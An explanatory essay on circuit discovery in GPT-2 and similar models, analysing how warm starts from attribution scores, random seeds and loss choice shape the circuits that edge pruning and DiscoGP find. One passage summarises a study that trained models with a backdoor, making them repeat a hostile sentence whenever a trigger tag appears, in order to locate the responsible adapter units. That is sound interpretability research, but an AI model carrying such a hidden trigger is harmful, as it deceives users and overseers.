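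In the two-edge example with equal penalties, the edge with the larger initial value always ends up in the circuit, but that rule failed here. A large initial strength for the matching step in layers 1 and 2 seemed to favour the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which does not use that step. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 tended to appear only when both initial strengths were large, even though one of them belongs to a rival circuit. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3, which allows the circuit in layers 1 and 2 to form. Even with only three possible circuits and two varying initial strengths, the outcome was hard to predict.

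The experiment is heavily simplified, with no MLPs and some of the attention weights fixed. It also concerns dependence on the model's initial weights, whereas warm starts raise the question of dependence on the search's initial mask. If two models learned different induction circuits because their initial weights differed, a search that reports a different circuit for each is correct. But if a search reports two circuits for the same trained model because its initial masks differed, the difference comes from the search. Both circuits may still work, as in the two-edge example, but neither run alone would show that the other circuit exists. To measure the effect of the search's starting point, a researcher therefore has to keep the trained weights fixed and vary only the initial mask.

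## What happens when a search starts from heuristic scores?

In 2025, two teams published versions of edge pruning that take their initial mask from attribution scores. Edge pruning alone takes most of an hour for IOI on GPT-2 small, while EAP takes seconds, so starting the search near a good circuit could save a lot of time. The ranking from the scores serves as the search's prior, and it does little harm if training can overturn it wherever it is wrong. Otherwise, the finished circuit may repeat errors that edge pruning ought to correct.

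Makou and colleagues list mask initialization among the settings that mask learning introduces, along with the learning rate and the weight on sparsity. They also observe that researchers typically report the resulting circuit as a single fixed object, which hides any influence these settings had.

### From EAP-IG scores to a starting mask

Mondorf and colleagues first compute an EAP-IG score for every edge and drop the sign, so an edge that works against the correct answer counts as much as one that works towards it if their scores are the same size. Within each layer, they then replace the scores with ranks from 0 for the weakest edge to 1 for the strongest. If three edges in a layer scored 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01, their ranks would be 1, 0.5 and 0.

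This step discards much of what EAP-IG measured. The ranks don't show that the strongest of the three edges scored far above the others. They don't show differences between layers either, so a layer that hardly affects the answer starts with the same spread of ranks as one that largely determines it. The search starts with an ordering of the edges within each layer and must still determine how many edges to include from each layer.

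Next, a logistic curve turns each rank into a keep-probability. Mondorf and colleagues fit the curve so that the average keep-probability gives a starting sparsity chosen in advance. They use a starting sparsity of 90 per cent for GPT-2 and 95 per cent for Qwen-2.5, so the average keep-probabilities are 10 and 5 per cent. Finally, they convert each keep-probability into a value of $\log\alpha$, the number that edge pruning trains, and clip extreme values. The second mask, which switches off whole components, starts with every component on.

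Training then runs for 1,000 steps instead of the original method's 3,000. Chen and colleagues count the noise in each training step and the initial $\log\alpha$ as separate sources of randomness in edge pruning. A warm start removes only the randomness in the initial $\log\alpha$, so two runs that start from the same scores may still end with different circuits.

The warm start also changes which other edges are open when the search evaluates an edge. Bhaskar and colleagues raise the sparsity target from 0, so early in their search nothing forces edges to close, and the search can measure each edge's effect while most of the others are open. A search that starts at 90 or 95 per cent sparsity skips this phase, so whether an edge looks useful in the first steps depends on which other edges scored highly.

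### HAP: a hard prior or a soft one?

In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested the other warm start, hybrid attribution and pruning (HAP), on IOI in GPT-2 small. As their main text describes it, EAP scores every edge, HAP masks out low-scoring edges, and edge pruning searches the remaining subgraph. They set the threshold very low to keep edges that score poorly alone but matter in combination with others.

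Their appendix instead describes a method that changes the starting values. It rescales the scores to between −1 and 1, builds an initial $\log\alpha$ from them, and uses these values in place of edge pruning's usual ones. A program could filter the edges and then set starting values for those that remain, but the two operations have very different consequences.

Filtering edges by their EAP scores imposes a hard prior, because training cannot restore an edge that the filter removed. The final circuit will therefore lack any important edge that EAP wrongly scored below the threshold. Starting an edge at a low value imposes only a soft prior, since the edge stays in the search and training can still raise its value.

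In the two-edge example, EAP gives both interchangeable edges a score of zero, so a filter would exclude both and destroy the behaviour. A soft start would instead give both a low value, and as soon as the noise opened one of them, the gradient would show that it was useful.

### How firmly a starting value binds

A soft prior can still be nearly as restrictive as a hard one if its starting values are extreme enough. In edge pruning, clipping sets an edge's mask $z$ to zero whenever $s$ is at or below 1/12, because $1.2\,s - 0.1$ is then no greater than zero. Solving for the noise that keeps $s$ above 1/12 gives the probability that the edge is at least partly open on a given step:

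$$P(z>0) = \sigma\big(1.5\,(\log\alpha + 2.4)\big).$$

The 2.4 is the natural logarithm of 11, since the odds corresponding to 1/12 are 1 to 11. The 1.5 comes from the temperature of 2/3. Since a mask clipped to zero gets no gradient from the fidelity loss, the formula also gives, to a close approximation for low values of $\log\alpha$, the share of steps on which training can learn whether the edge is useful. For a search of 1,000 steps, it gives these figures:

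| Starting $\log\alpha$ | Chance of being open on each step | Expected open steps | Chance of never opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 89% | 891 | almost 0 |
| −2.4 | 50% | 500 | almost 0 |
| −5 | 2% | 20 | almost 0 |
| −8 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 80% |
| Excluded by a filter | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Starting an edge at −1 hardly puts it at a disadvantage. An edge that starts at −5 receives a gradient on about 20 steps. At −8, four edges in five would stay shut for the entire search, so the soft prior would exclude them just as a filter would. A high start can similarly hold an edge open, because clipping also removes the gradient when a mask reaches 1, and an edge that starts at +5 is fully open on 98 per cent of steps.

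These figures assume that $\log\alpha$ stays at its starting value, but the sparsity term changes it throughout training. This term depends on how likely each edge is to be open, so it can act on an edge even when the current draw has closed it. It pushes edges towards closing when the circuit has more open edges than the target allows, and towards opening when it has too few, regardless of what each edge contributes to the behaviour. A warm-started search that begins at 90 per cent sparsity and aims for 97.5 per cent mostly needs to close edges, so the sparsity term will tend to push a low-ranked edge further towards closing.

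The table shows how much evidence an edge is likely to receive at its starting value, but the final result also depends on the step size, which affects how strongly training responds to that evidence. Mondorf and colleagues used learning rates of 0.4 and 0.8 for the edge masks. With an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, ten steps in the same direction at 0.8 could move $\log\alpha$ by about 8. A few informative draws might then bring an edge that started at −5 into the circuit. A run of steps in which only the sparsity term acts could also drive an edge from −1 to a value from which it would rarely open again.

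If Gu and colleagues write the rescaled scores directly into $\log\alpha$, their soft start constrains the search very little. The lowest-scoring edge would start at −1 and be open on 89 per cent of steps, while the highest-scoring edge would start at 1 and be open on 99 per cent.

For Mondorf and colleagues, the answer depends on how they define the keep-probability $p$. They say that they use the inverse of the stretched sigmoid, which suggests that $p$ is the value the mask would have without noise. The starting value is then

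$$\log\alpha = \ln\frac{p + 0.1}{1.1 - p},$$

which cannot fall below −2.4 even when $p$ is 0. If $p$ were instead the probability that the edge is open, the starting value would be

$$\log\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - 2.4,$$

and only the clipping of extreme values would limit how low it could go.

Suppose the logistic curve has a slope of 20 and an average of 0.10. The middle-ranked edge in each layer then has a keep-probability of about 0.0003. Under the first formula, its $\log\alpha$ starts at −2.4 and the edge is open on about half of all steps. Under the second, $\log\alpha$ starts at −7.8 and the edge would probably never open. A small difference in the conversion therefore turns a mild prior into one that is close to a filter, which is a good reason to publish the distribution of initial $\log\alpha$ values along with the circuit.

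### What the warm starts gained

Mondorf and colleagues compared their methods with EAP-IG in the public contest based on the MIB benchmark. They used IOI on GPT-2 small, and both IOI and a multiple-choice task (MCQA) on a Qwen-2.5 model with half a billion parameters. These are the results on the contest's private test set, where higher CPR and lower CMD are better:

| Measure and method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Mean |
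|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR, EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| CPR, warm-started edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| CPR, average of three EAP variants | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| CPR, hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| CMD, EAP-IG | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CMD, warm-started edge pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| CMD, average of three EAP variants | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
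| CMD, hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Refining the scores raised mean CPR from 1.59 to 1.75, but nearly all the gain came from GPT-2. On Qwen, CPR fell by 0.02 on one task and rose by 0.01 on the other. CMD got slightly worse in all three cases.

This pattern makes it hard to read the gain as progress towards the network's mechanism. A CPR of 2.37 means that the circuits outperformed the full network on average, but CMD, which measures how closely they imitate it, did not improve. The tuning may have contributed. Mondorf and colleagues searched over ten settings for the combination that minimized CMD minus CPR on validation data. Since CPR varied by tenths and CMD by hundredths, the search mostly selected for high CPR.

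On the public test set, mean CPR rose only from 1.55 to 1.61, and on MCQA it fell from 1.16 to 0.99. Mondorf and colleagues advise caution about these figures because they could not reproduce the published baselines exactly. Neither set of results includes a measure of variation between runs, so the small differences on Qwen are hard to interpret.

Gu and colleagues compared HAP with the two methods it combines, EAP and edge pruning, at about 94 per cent sparsity, which leaves roughly 1,950 edges in a GPT-2 small circuit. HAP's accuracy was 0.759, compared with 0.698 for EAP and 0.772 for edge pruning. They describe this accuracy as a comparison with the circuit that researchers had found by hand, which is an imperfect standard for the reasons Hanna and colleagues gave. HAP's logit difference was 3.42, against 3.48 for edge pruning, and its KL divergence was slightly better, at 0.188 against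 0.190.

HAP took 1,579 seconds, 46 per cent less time than edge pruning, which took 2,921. Changing the initial mask does not make any single training step faster, so HAP must have taken fewer steps or computed a smaller graph. A smaller graph would suggest that the filter, and with it the hard prior, was responsible for at least part of the speedup.

A case study in the same paper gives the best evidence that refinement can override low scores. IOI depends on S-inhibition heads, which stop later heads from copying the repeated name ("John" in the example). These heads work by influencing other heads, and EAP gives them low scores. When Gu and colleagues used EAP alone to select a very sparse circuit, the circuit left out some of these heads. HAP kept all four that they looked for, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8.

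HAP could do this because its threshold was generous enough to leave the heads' edges in the search. Training then kept edges that the scores would have discarded, so the order of the scores within the retained subgraph did not determine which edges survived. The case study does not show whether the threshold excluded other edges that belonged in the circuit. Gu and colleagues had not yet tuned that threshold, and they tested only one task and one model.

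### Where the scores survive by construction

In Mondorf and colleagues' method, the attribution scores can affect the result even if training completely reorders the mask. A finished mask shows how far each edge is kept, but not whether it helps or hinders the correct answer. To turn the mask back into signed scores for the benchmark, they tried two ways of finding the signs.

Each edge's sign can be computed afresh or copied from the original EAP-IG scores. To compute it afresh, the network is run with each edge blended according to the finished mask, and the gradient of a measure such as KL divergence with respect to the edge's mask value determines the sign. Tuning selected the method for each model and task, with fresh signs for GPT-2 and copied signs for both Qwen runs.

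Copying an edge's sign from EAP-IG can reverse what training found. An edge may work against the correct answer in the full network but help in a sparse circuit, where the edges it normally counteracts are missing. Training might then give it a mask value near 1, but a negative sign from EAP-IG would still put it at the bottom of a signed ranking.

The choice of signs also complicates the comparison between models. GPT-2 is the only case with a substantial gain in CPR and the only one with fresh signs. Because CPR rises when a circuit leaves out edges that hinder the correct answer, better signs could explain some of the gain even if the mask keeps the same edges. Scoring the same GPT-2 mask with copied signs would separate the two effects, but the published results do not include that test.

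The hybrid entry, which got the highest mean CPR, also uses attribution scores directly. It averages the learned mask, which started from attribution scores, with the scores from plain EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends inputs and one that blends internal activations. Adding the learned mask seems to have made almost no difference on Qwen IOI, where the hybrid and the average of the three EAP variants have the same CPR and CMD to two decimal places on both the private and public test sets. Adding the mask raised CPR from 2.11 to 2.43 on GPT-2 and from 0.79 to 1.19 on MCQA.

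The hybrid's success is poor evidence that edge pruning found a mechanism independently of EAP. Averaging several methods was still a sensible approach for the contest, which rewarded high scores.

### What the experiments did not measure

Mondorf and colleagues do not report how much their final circuits overlap with the ones they started from, so a reader can't tell whether 1,000 steps replaced most of the high-ranked edges or only reordered them. Edges are ranked within layers, so those favoured at the start don't necessarily have the highest EAP-IG scores overall. The comparison would therefore need the initial mask as well as the original scores.

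Their tables also contain no run of edge pruning from its standard start. They compare the refined scores with the unrefined ones, which shows what edge pruning added to EAP-IG but not whether starting from EAP-IG scores helped edge pruning. A random start with the same 1,000 steps might have done as well, or much worse. Gu and colleagues do include ordinary edge pruning, which performed similarly. Both searches may have found nearly the same circuit, or different circuits that work equally well.

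Neither team tried starting from shuffled scores, which would keep the same initial values but assign them to the wrong edges. As one part of a full control experiment, this run would show whether a warm start helps because it favours the right edges or only because its values have a convenient size and spread.

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have made these measurements for warm-started edge pruning. The nearest test, in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of search. The researchers trained models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a prompt contained a trigger tag, changing only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. They then searched for the adapter units responsible for this backdoor.

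One of their searches goes through the units once and drops the unnecessary ones. The researchers ran it in the order of the attribution scores and in random orders. They accepted a circuit only if removing it eliminated the behaviour on every test prompt and keeping it alone preserved the behaviour about as well as the intact adapter did. Every random-order circuit passed, yet the overlap was only 7 to 23 per cent. In this setting, the score order strongly affected which circuit the search returned, and the tests could not show that one order was right and the others wrong.

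In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the ranking also affected quality. The method alternates between pruning edges and retraining the model to concentrate the behaviour in fewer edges. When the researchers replaced the attribution ranking with a random one and changed nothing else, the circuits became a median of 50 times larger. Even in the closest case, the circuit was 2.6 times as large.

Heuristic scores can provide information about where to search, and a search may do badly without them. But because this method changes the network's weights as it prunes, the circuits it finds depend partly on the pruning order. Edge pruning leaves the weights unchanged, so it may not get the same benefit from heuristic scores.

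### Shuffled and strengthened priors in other kinds of mask

Two studies from 2026 ran the missing comparisons on masks used for other purposes. They can show how a prior may behave during mask learning, but not how EAP-IG scores behave in circuit discovery.

*MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses masks to build a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through a few of several alternative blocks. It freezes the weights of a pretrained model's MLP layers and learns four masks for each converted layer. Each mask keeps half of the layer's weights and acts as one expert.

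The masks started from random values, from the sizes of the pretrained weights, or from those same sizes shuffled into the wrong places. The researchers tried masks that remove whole neurons, masks that remove any individual weights, and masks that keep two of every four neighbouring weights. On GQA, a test of questions about images, the version built on Qwen3-1.7B answered these percentages correctly:

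| What the mask selects | Random start | Weight sizes | Shuffled weight sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 58.51 | 58.90 | 51.54 |
| Individual weights | 60.20 | 62.06 | 60.88 |
| Two of every four weights | 54.44 | 62.08 | 60.68 |

Starting from the correct weight sizes gave the best result in every row. For whole neurons, they were barely better than a random start, but the shuffled sizes were 7 points worse. Training did not undo the damage from the misleading prior, even though these masks, unlike the clipped ones in edge pruning, still receive gradients for the weights they have removed.

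In the last row, however, shuffled sizes gave about 82 per cent of the improvement that correct sizes gave over a random start, so most of the improvement did not depend on favouring the right weights. Shuffling preserves the overall size and spread of the initial values, which may affect how readily training changes the mask. A warm start for edge pruning could also beat a random start for reasons unrelated to what EAP-IG found, and a researcher who didn't test shuffled scores would credit the ranking for the whole gain.

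Even for the type of mask in the last row, the size of the effect depended on the task. Shuffled sizes kept about 60 per cent of the gain on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, and none of it on ScienceQA. With a Gemma model and whole-neuron masks, shuffled and random starts performed almost equally on GQA, at 53.16 and 53.13 per cent, while starts from the correct weight sizes reached 56.65. These results support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the location of the important weights matters, but they don't support a general estimate of how much.

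The other study, *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), varied the strength of the prior. It added a learnable mask to a transformer's attention to favour some connections between positions and suppress others. Mask entries started at $+c$ for pairs of positions that ought to interact and at $-c$ for the rest. The researchers knew the correct pattern for each task, so their prior, unlike attribution scores, was correct by design.

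One task was to multiply two inputs, each either 1 or −1. The training data excluded the case where both are −1. On the other three cases, $x_1 x_2$ and the simpler formula $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ give the same answers, so both fit the training data equally well. On the excluded case, the product is 1 but the simpler formula gives −3.

The transformer got every familiar case right at every value of $c$ tested. It got every unfamiliar case wrong with $c$ at 1 or 5, 59 per cent of them right on average at 10, with very large differences between runs, and all of them right at 20. The strength of the start determined which of two rules the network learned, but you could not tell which from its performance on the training cases.

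Other tasks needed a smaller $c$. In one that involves products of three neighbouring inputs, accuracy on unfamiliar cases rose from 20 per cent at $c = 1$ to 92 per cent at $c = 5$. Masks that started from random values or zeros gave no consistent benefit on any of the logic tasks, so the improvement came from the pattern in the mask rather than the additional parameters.

Ma and colleagues also explain why a strong mask persists. Let $a$ be the share of attention that a position receives, and let $m$ be the mask value for that position. When $m$ changes, the attention changes at the rate

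$$\frac{da}{dm} = a(1-a)\,\sigma(-m).$$

At $m = 1$ the last factor is 0.27, but at $m = 20$ it is about two billionths, so training can barely change a connection that started fully open. A connection that started at −20 gets almost no attention, so the first part of the product is tiny. During training, the attention patterns moved only 0.01 to 0.21 in KL divergence from where they began, while patterns that the researchers had built into the ordinary attention weights moved 2.2 to 2.9.

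This resembles the way extreme starting values persist in edge pruning, except that here persistence helped. A prior that resists training preserves its errors as much as its correct information. On image classification, where the researchers' pattern was only roughly suitable, a learnable mask did better than a fixed one. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, was 77.3 per cent with no mask, 79.8 per cent with a fixed mask and 82.1 per cent with a learnable one. Attribution scores are also only roughly right, which favours using them as a soft prior rather than as a filter.

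### Learned masks against attribution rankings

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far a search should move from its scores if nothing holds it back. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They wanted each neuron to depend on so few others that a person could follow the computation. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

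For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a fixed target. They masked nodes instead of edges, where a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They set each removed node to its average value over the training data. As a baseline, they ranked the nodes by gradient attribution and kept the highest-ranked ones.

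Mask learning produced much smaller circuits than the attribution ranking at every target loss. Since both methods selected from the same nodes, the ranking must have placed many unnecessary nodes above ones that the learned circuits needed. Unlike the ranking, mask learning can drop a node when other nodes already perform the same function.

Their masks started from random noise, not scores. In the settings from which tuning began, the noise had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Any node with a positive mask value was in the circuit, so practically every node was included at the start. The researchers also kept every mask value between −1 and 1. A step function switched nodes on and off, but they used the slope of a sigmoid in its place when computing gradients, so that gradients could reach removed nodes. At a temperature of 1, that slope at either limit is still 79 per cent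 of its maximum, so a node could return at any point in training. No starting value could constrain the search as −8 does in edge pruning.

Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task, adjusting settings that included the average and spread of the initial noise. They report that results were usually poor at first and improved dramatically with tuning. The learned circuits still contained a few nodes with almost no effect, which they removed by hand in the circuits they studied closely.

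It is uncertain whether the gap between edge pruning and EAP-IG is equally large in an ordinary network such as GPT-2, where circuits are less compact and EAP-IG is a better score than a single gradient. If it is, a successful warm-started search would have to abandon much of its initial ranking. High overlap between the starting and final circuits would then suggest that the starting point had constrained the search too much or that 1,000 steps were too few.

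## Do searches from different random starts find the same circuit?

The simplest way to test whether a random start affects a circuit search is to repeat the search with different seeds and change nothing else. If every seed leads to the same circuit, the starting point doesn't affect the result. If the seeds lead to different circuits that all perform the task, a single run is weak evidence about the network's mechanism.

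Chen and colleagues published a large test of this kind in May 2026. They reject the assumption that each ability of a language model comes from one unique, or nearly unique, circuit, which they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis. They also reject the weaker idea that all good circuits for a task share an essential core. Their experiments show that one run of mask learning fails to identify a unique set of edges. But their runs agree far more than chance would predict, and their case against a common core is weaker than it first appears.

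### Nine tasks, twenty seeds

They ran DiscoGP on GPT-2 small, masking edges but not individual weights. The nine tasks were IOI, Docstring (naming the arguments of a Python function), and seven grammar tests, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself". For each task they trained 20 circuits that differed only in the random seed. The IOI circuits kept 987 edges on average, about 3 per cent of the network, and even the least accurate got 99.7 per cent of the prompts right.

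They also compared one pair of circuits per task. Every circuit in these pairs was at least 97 per cent accurate, yet the two circuits in a pair overlapped by only 18 to 26 per cent. Five of the tasks are shown here, with the overlap that random circuits of average size would have:

| Task | Overlap of two circuits | Overlap by chance | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
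| IOI | 18.5% | 1.5% | 20 | 6,560 |
| Pronoun gender | 21.0% | 1.2% | 21 | 4,758 |
| Pronoun number | 21.1% | 1.1% | 26 | 4,531 |
| Determiner and noun | 22.8% | 0.8% | 17 | 3,134 |
| Docstring | 21.3% | 1.7% | 39 | 6,719 |

A second model, Pythia-160M, gave similar results. Its 20 IOI circuits shared 50 of 11,112 edges, although the circuits were only about 80 per cent accurate.

The seed also sets the noise in every training step, so these figures measure the combined effect of the start and the noise. Repeating the runs with the same initial mask and different noise would show how much of the disagreement comes from the start.

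### How much overlap would chance produce?

The two IOI circuits in the table share 292 edges, nearly eleven times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share on average. The circuits have 897 and 971 edges, and GPT-2 small has 32,491. Two circuits of $n_1$ and $n_2$ edges, drawn at random from a network of $N$ edges, share $n_1 n_2/N$ edges on average, which here is about 27 edges, an overlap of 1.5 per cent.

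Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is well above chance, but they worry that a researcher who tries only a few seeds might take 20 per cent as a sign that the method is stable. They call this an "illusion of algorithmic consistency". The warning is fair, since about two thirds of the edges in either circuit are missing from the other, but it would be just as wrong to call the two circuits unrelated.

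Random edges are also a weak baseline. A working circuit has to carry information from the input to the output, and some edges lie on far more of the possible routes than others, so any two working circuits might share edges, whatever their tasks. A stricter comparison would use random circuits that connect input to output and have the same number of edges in each layer as the real ones.

In older work, Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP circuits for different grammar tasks and found overlaps of 15 to 21 per cent. In the same group of tasks, Chen and colleagues' pairs of circuits for a single task overlap by 20 to 26 per cent. Two circuits for one task are therefore only slightly more alike than circuits for two related tasks, though the comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues' circuits also left out individual weights. Yu and colleagues' overlaps differ from one another by only a few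 percentage points. A change of seed could easily produce these differences, which Yu and colleagues interpreted as a sign that similar tasks use similar circuits.

### Why the common part of twenty circuits shrinks

The 20 IOI circuits have 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues take this small overlap as evidence that the runs are not converging on a core, and argue that random initialization cannot explain it. But the set of edges common to all runs can't grow as runs are added, because any run that omits an edge removes it from the set.

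If edge $e$ appears in a run with probability $p_e$, and the runs are independent, the expected number of edges common to $n$ runs is

$$\sum_e p_e^{\,n}.$$

An edge that appears in 95 per cent of runs has only a 36 per cent chance of appearing in all 20, and an edge that appears in 80 per cent of runs has about a 1 per cent chance. The intersection of the 20 runs could therefore exclude most of a core of very reliable edges.

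If the runs chose edges at random, their circuits would have almost no edges in common after a few runs. With every $p_e$ at 3 per cent, three circuits would share about one edge on average, and four would share 0.03. The actual number of shared edges fell from 897 to 292, then to 128, 98 and 64. It was 31 after eleven runs and 20 after twenty. Over the last nine runs, each new circuit removed about 5 per cent of the remaining edges on average, so the edges that remained were ones that nearly every run included.

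Together, the twenty circuits cover 6,560 edges, about a fifth of the network, whereas twenty random circuits of the same sizes would cover about 15,000. Only 82 of the 805 edges in the last run's circuit were new, compared with about 450 expected for a random circuit. The searches seem to draw on a limited pool of edges, a few of which appear in almost every circuit and many only occasionally.

For this reason, counting how many runs include each edge would be more informative than listing only the edges found in every run. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. In their ACDC experiments on a copying task, they varied how common the words in the prompts were. The edges shared across most of these conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Although the method and task were different,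 this result shows that circuits can differ in many edges and still share a set that accounts for nearly all of their performance.

### Pushing a search away from earlier circuits

Seeds reveal only the alternatives that a search happens to reach. To look for others deliberately, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to DiscoGP's loss for reusing edges from an earlier circuit $R$:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \sigma(l_i)}{N}.$$

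$N$ is again the number of edges in the network. DiscoGP's sparsity term already penalizes every open edge, and the new term adds an extra penalty for those in $R$. This method is called overlap-aware sheaf repulsion.

In the two-edge example, suppose that both edges have a penalty of 0.1 and that the first search kept edge 1. Adding more than about 0.35 to edge 1's penalty removes the local minimum there, so the next search ends at edge 2 from any start. If only edge 1 could perform the task, the same increase would leave the search with either a larger penalty or lower accuracy. A good second circuit is therefore evidence that an alternative exists.

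For IOI, the penalty produced two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both got every prompt right, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. On the other eight tasks, the overlaps were between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent, and every circuit was at least 91 per cent accurate.

A and B share about twice as many edges as chance would predict, though Chen and colleagues describe their 4.1 per cent overlap as close to chance. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9 per cent. A and B are also an extreme case, because Chen and colleagues chose the IOI pair with the lowest overlap. In their series of 20 runs per task, the first two circuits overlap by 12 to 18 per cent with the penalty and by 16 to 24 per cent without it. In one of the grammar tasks, all 20 runs had 17 edges in common, both with and without the penalty.

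A and B look much more alike when compared by their nodes, 64 per cent of which they share. But A uses 68 per cent of all the nodes in the network and B uses 73 per cent, and random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54 per cent. Node overlap is not a sensitive measure when each circuit contains so many nodes, so the 64 per cent figure is only weak evidence that A and B rely on the same components and differ only in wiring.

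Chen and colleagues argue that circuits such as A and B are both active during normal operation, unlike the backup heads that earlier researchers found, which take over only when the main heads fail. If A and B were independent, removing A should leave B working. But when Chen and colleagues removed A, the rest of the network got only 46.2 per cent of the prompts right, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges.

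One possible explanation is that B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A. Another is that the remaining 30,000 or so edges interfere with B when A is missing. DiscoGP's completeness term may also contribute, because it favours circuits whose removal ruins performance on the task. In any of these cases, A and B can each do the task alone under zero ablation, but they are not separate mechanisms that could replace each other in the working network.

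### The three-edge circuit

The edges common to all the repelled circuits are natural candidates for an essential core. For IOI, 11 edges appear in all 20 circuits, and a circuit cut down to 11 edges still got more than 90 per cent of the prompts right. Chen and colleagues searched that circuit exhaustively for the smallest subset that still worked and found one of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent.

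The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of attention head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then to the output. The head's queries and keys receive no input from the text, so its attention cannot depend on the words, and it averages evenly over the whole prompt.

The circuit therefore cannot track who gave what to whom. The clearest signal it can use is that the wrong name occurs twice and the right name once. Kevin Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to, so an even average would lower the repeated name's score the most. If the circuit works this way, its method is much cruder than that of the hand-found circuit, which relies on S-inhibition heads. High accuracy under zero ablation would then show only that these edges can solve most of the prompts, and the full network might solve them differently.

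Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full network, leaving all its other edges in place:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude from the second row that no single edge is indispensable. That is true of the full network, but removing one edge at a time is a weak test of importance. In the two-edge example, removing either edge alone also causes no loss, but removing both destroys the behaviour.

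The drop to 31 per cent is puzzling. Because the edges form a chain, removing one cuts the whole route, so removing a second should make no difference unless the edges also matter through other routes. An accuracy of 31 per cent is also well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the damaged network usually picks the wrong name. Whatever the explanation, removing these edges together has a large effect that testing them one at a time misses.

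On the full IOI task, the evidence favours a shared core. All 20 repelled circuits contain the three edges, despite the penalty for reusing them. Removing the three edges from those circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three from the start, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. They report that it still found good circuits when they prohibited only one. These results suggest that the task needs at least one of these edges, although a failed search does not prove that no accurate circuit exists without them.

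They reached the opposite conclusion by dividing IOI prompts according to whether the repeated name comes first, as in the John and Mary example, or second. When they ran the search separately on each kind, again with the three edges prohibited, it found sparse circuits that worked well.

But dividing the task also makes it easier. In the first kind of prompt, the right answer is always the second name, and in the second kind, it is always the first. A circuit for only one kind can therefore use position alone, without identifying which name is repeated. The experiment shows that GPT-2 can solve each easier task without the three edges, but not that it can identify the repeated name without them. Testing each circuit on the other kind of prompt would show whether it performs the general task or relies on position.

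### What the loss requires

Edge pruning uses a different loss, and its circuits vary less from seed to seed. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with 12 seeds for each of three tasks and compared all 66 pairs of circuits per task. Sparsity and KL divergence were nearly the same across seeds. Most pairs overlapped by 0.5 to 0.7, which they called high but "still far from 1". They suggested that some components may be vital and others redundant.

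Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two losses. One was the original KL divergence, which covers the whole output distribution, and the other was DiscoGP's task loss, which covers only the right answer. They report the lowest overlap between any two circuits:

| Task and loss | Lowest overlap | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, whole output | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| IOI, task only | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
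| Docstring, whole output | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Docstring, task only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |

These are minimums, so they are not directly comparable with Bhaskar and colleagues' typical range or with the DiscoGP pairs. The minimum also tends to fall as seeds are added, and Chen and colleagues do not say how many they used for this table. Still, the loss made a large difference. Circuit size cannot explain that difference for IOI, because random circuits of either size would overlap by less than 1 per cent. Even 0.064 is about thirteen times chance.

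A small change to the two-edge example shows why the choice of loss can determine whether runs agree. Suppose that either edge alone is enough to make "Mary" the answer, but edge 1 also makes "her" slightly more likely and edge 2 does the same for "the". In the full network, both edges are open and both side effects occur. With the task-only loss, a search can keep either edge, so two runs may have no edge in common. With KL divergence, leaving out either edge raises the loss because its side effect is missing. If that increase is larger than the penalty for keeping the edge, every run keeps both edges and finds the same circuit.

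A real network has many more side effects. The task loss depends on one probability per prompt, while KL divergence compares the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Far fewer masks can match all of these probabilities.

Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits found with KL divergence only appear stable, because the loss forces them to keep edges unrelated to the task. The Docstring results partly support this. The whole-output circuits had twice as many edges as the task-only ones and were 11.5 percentage points less accurate, so some of the extra edges contributed to other predictions.

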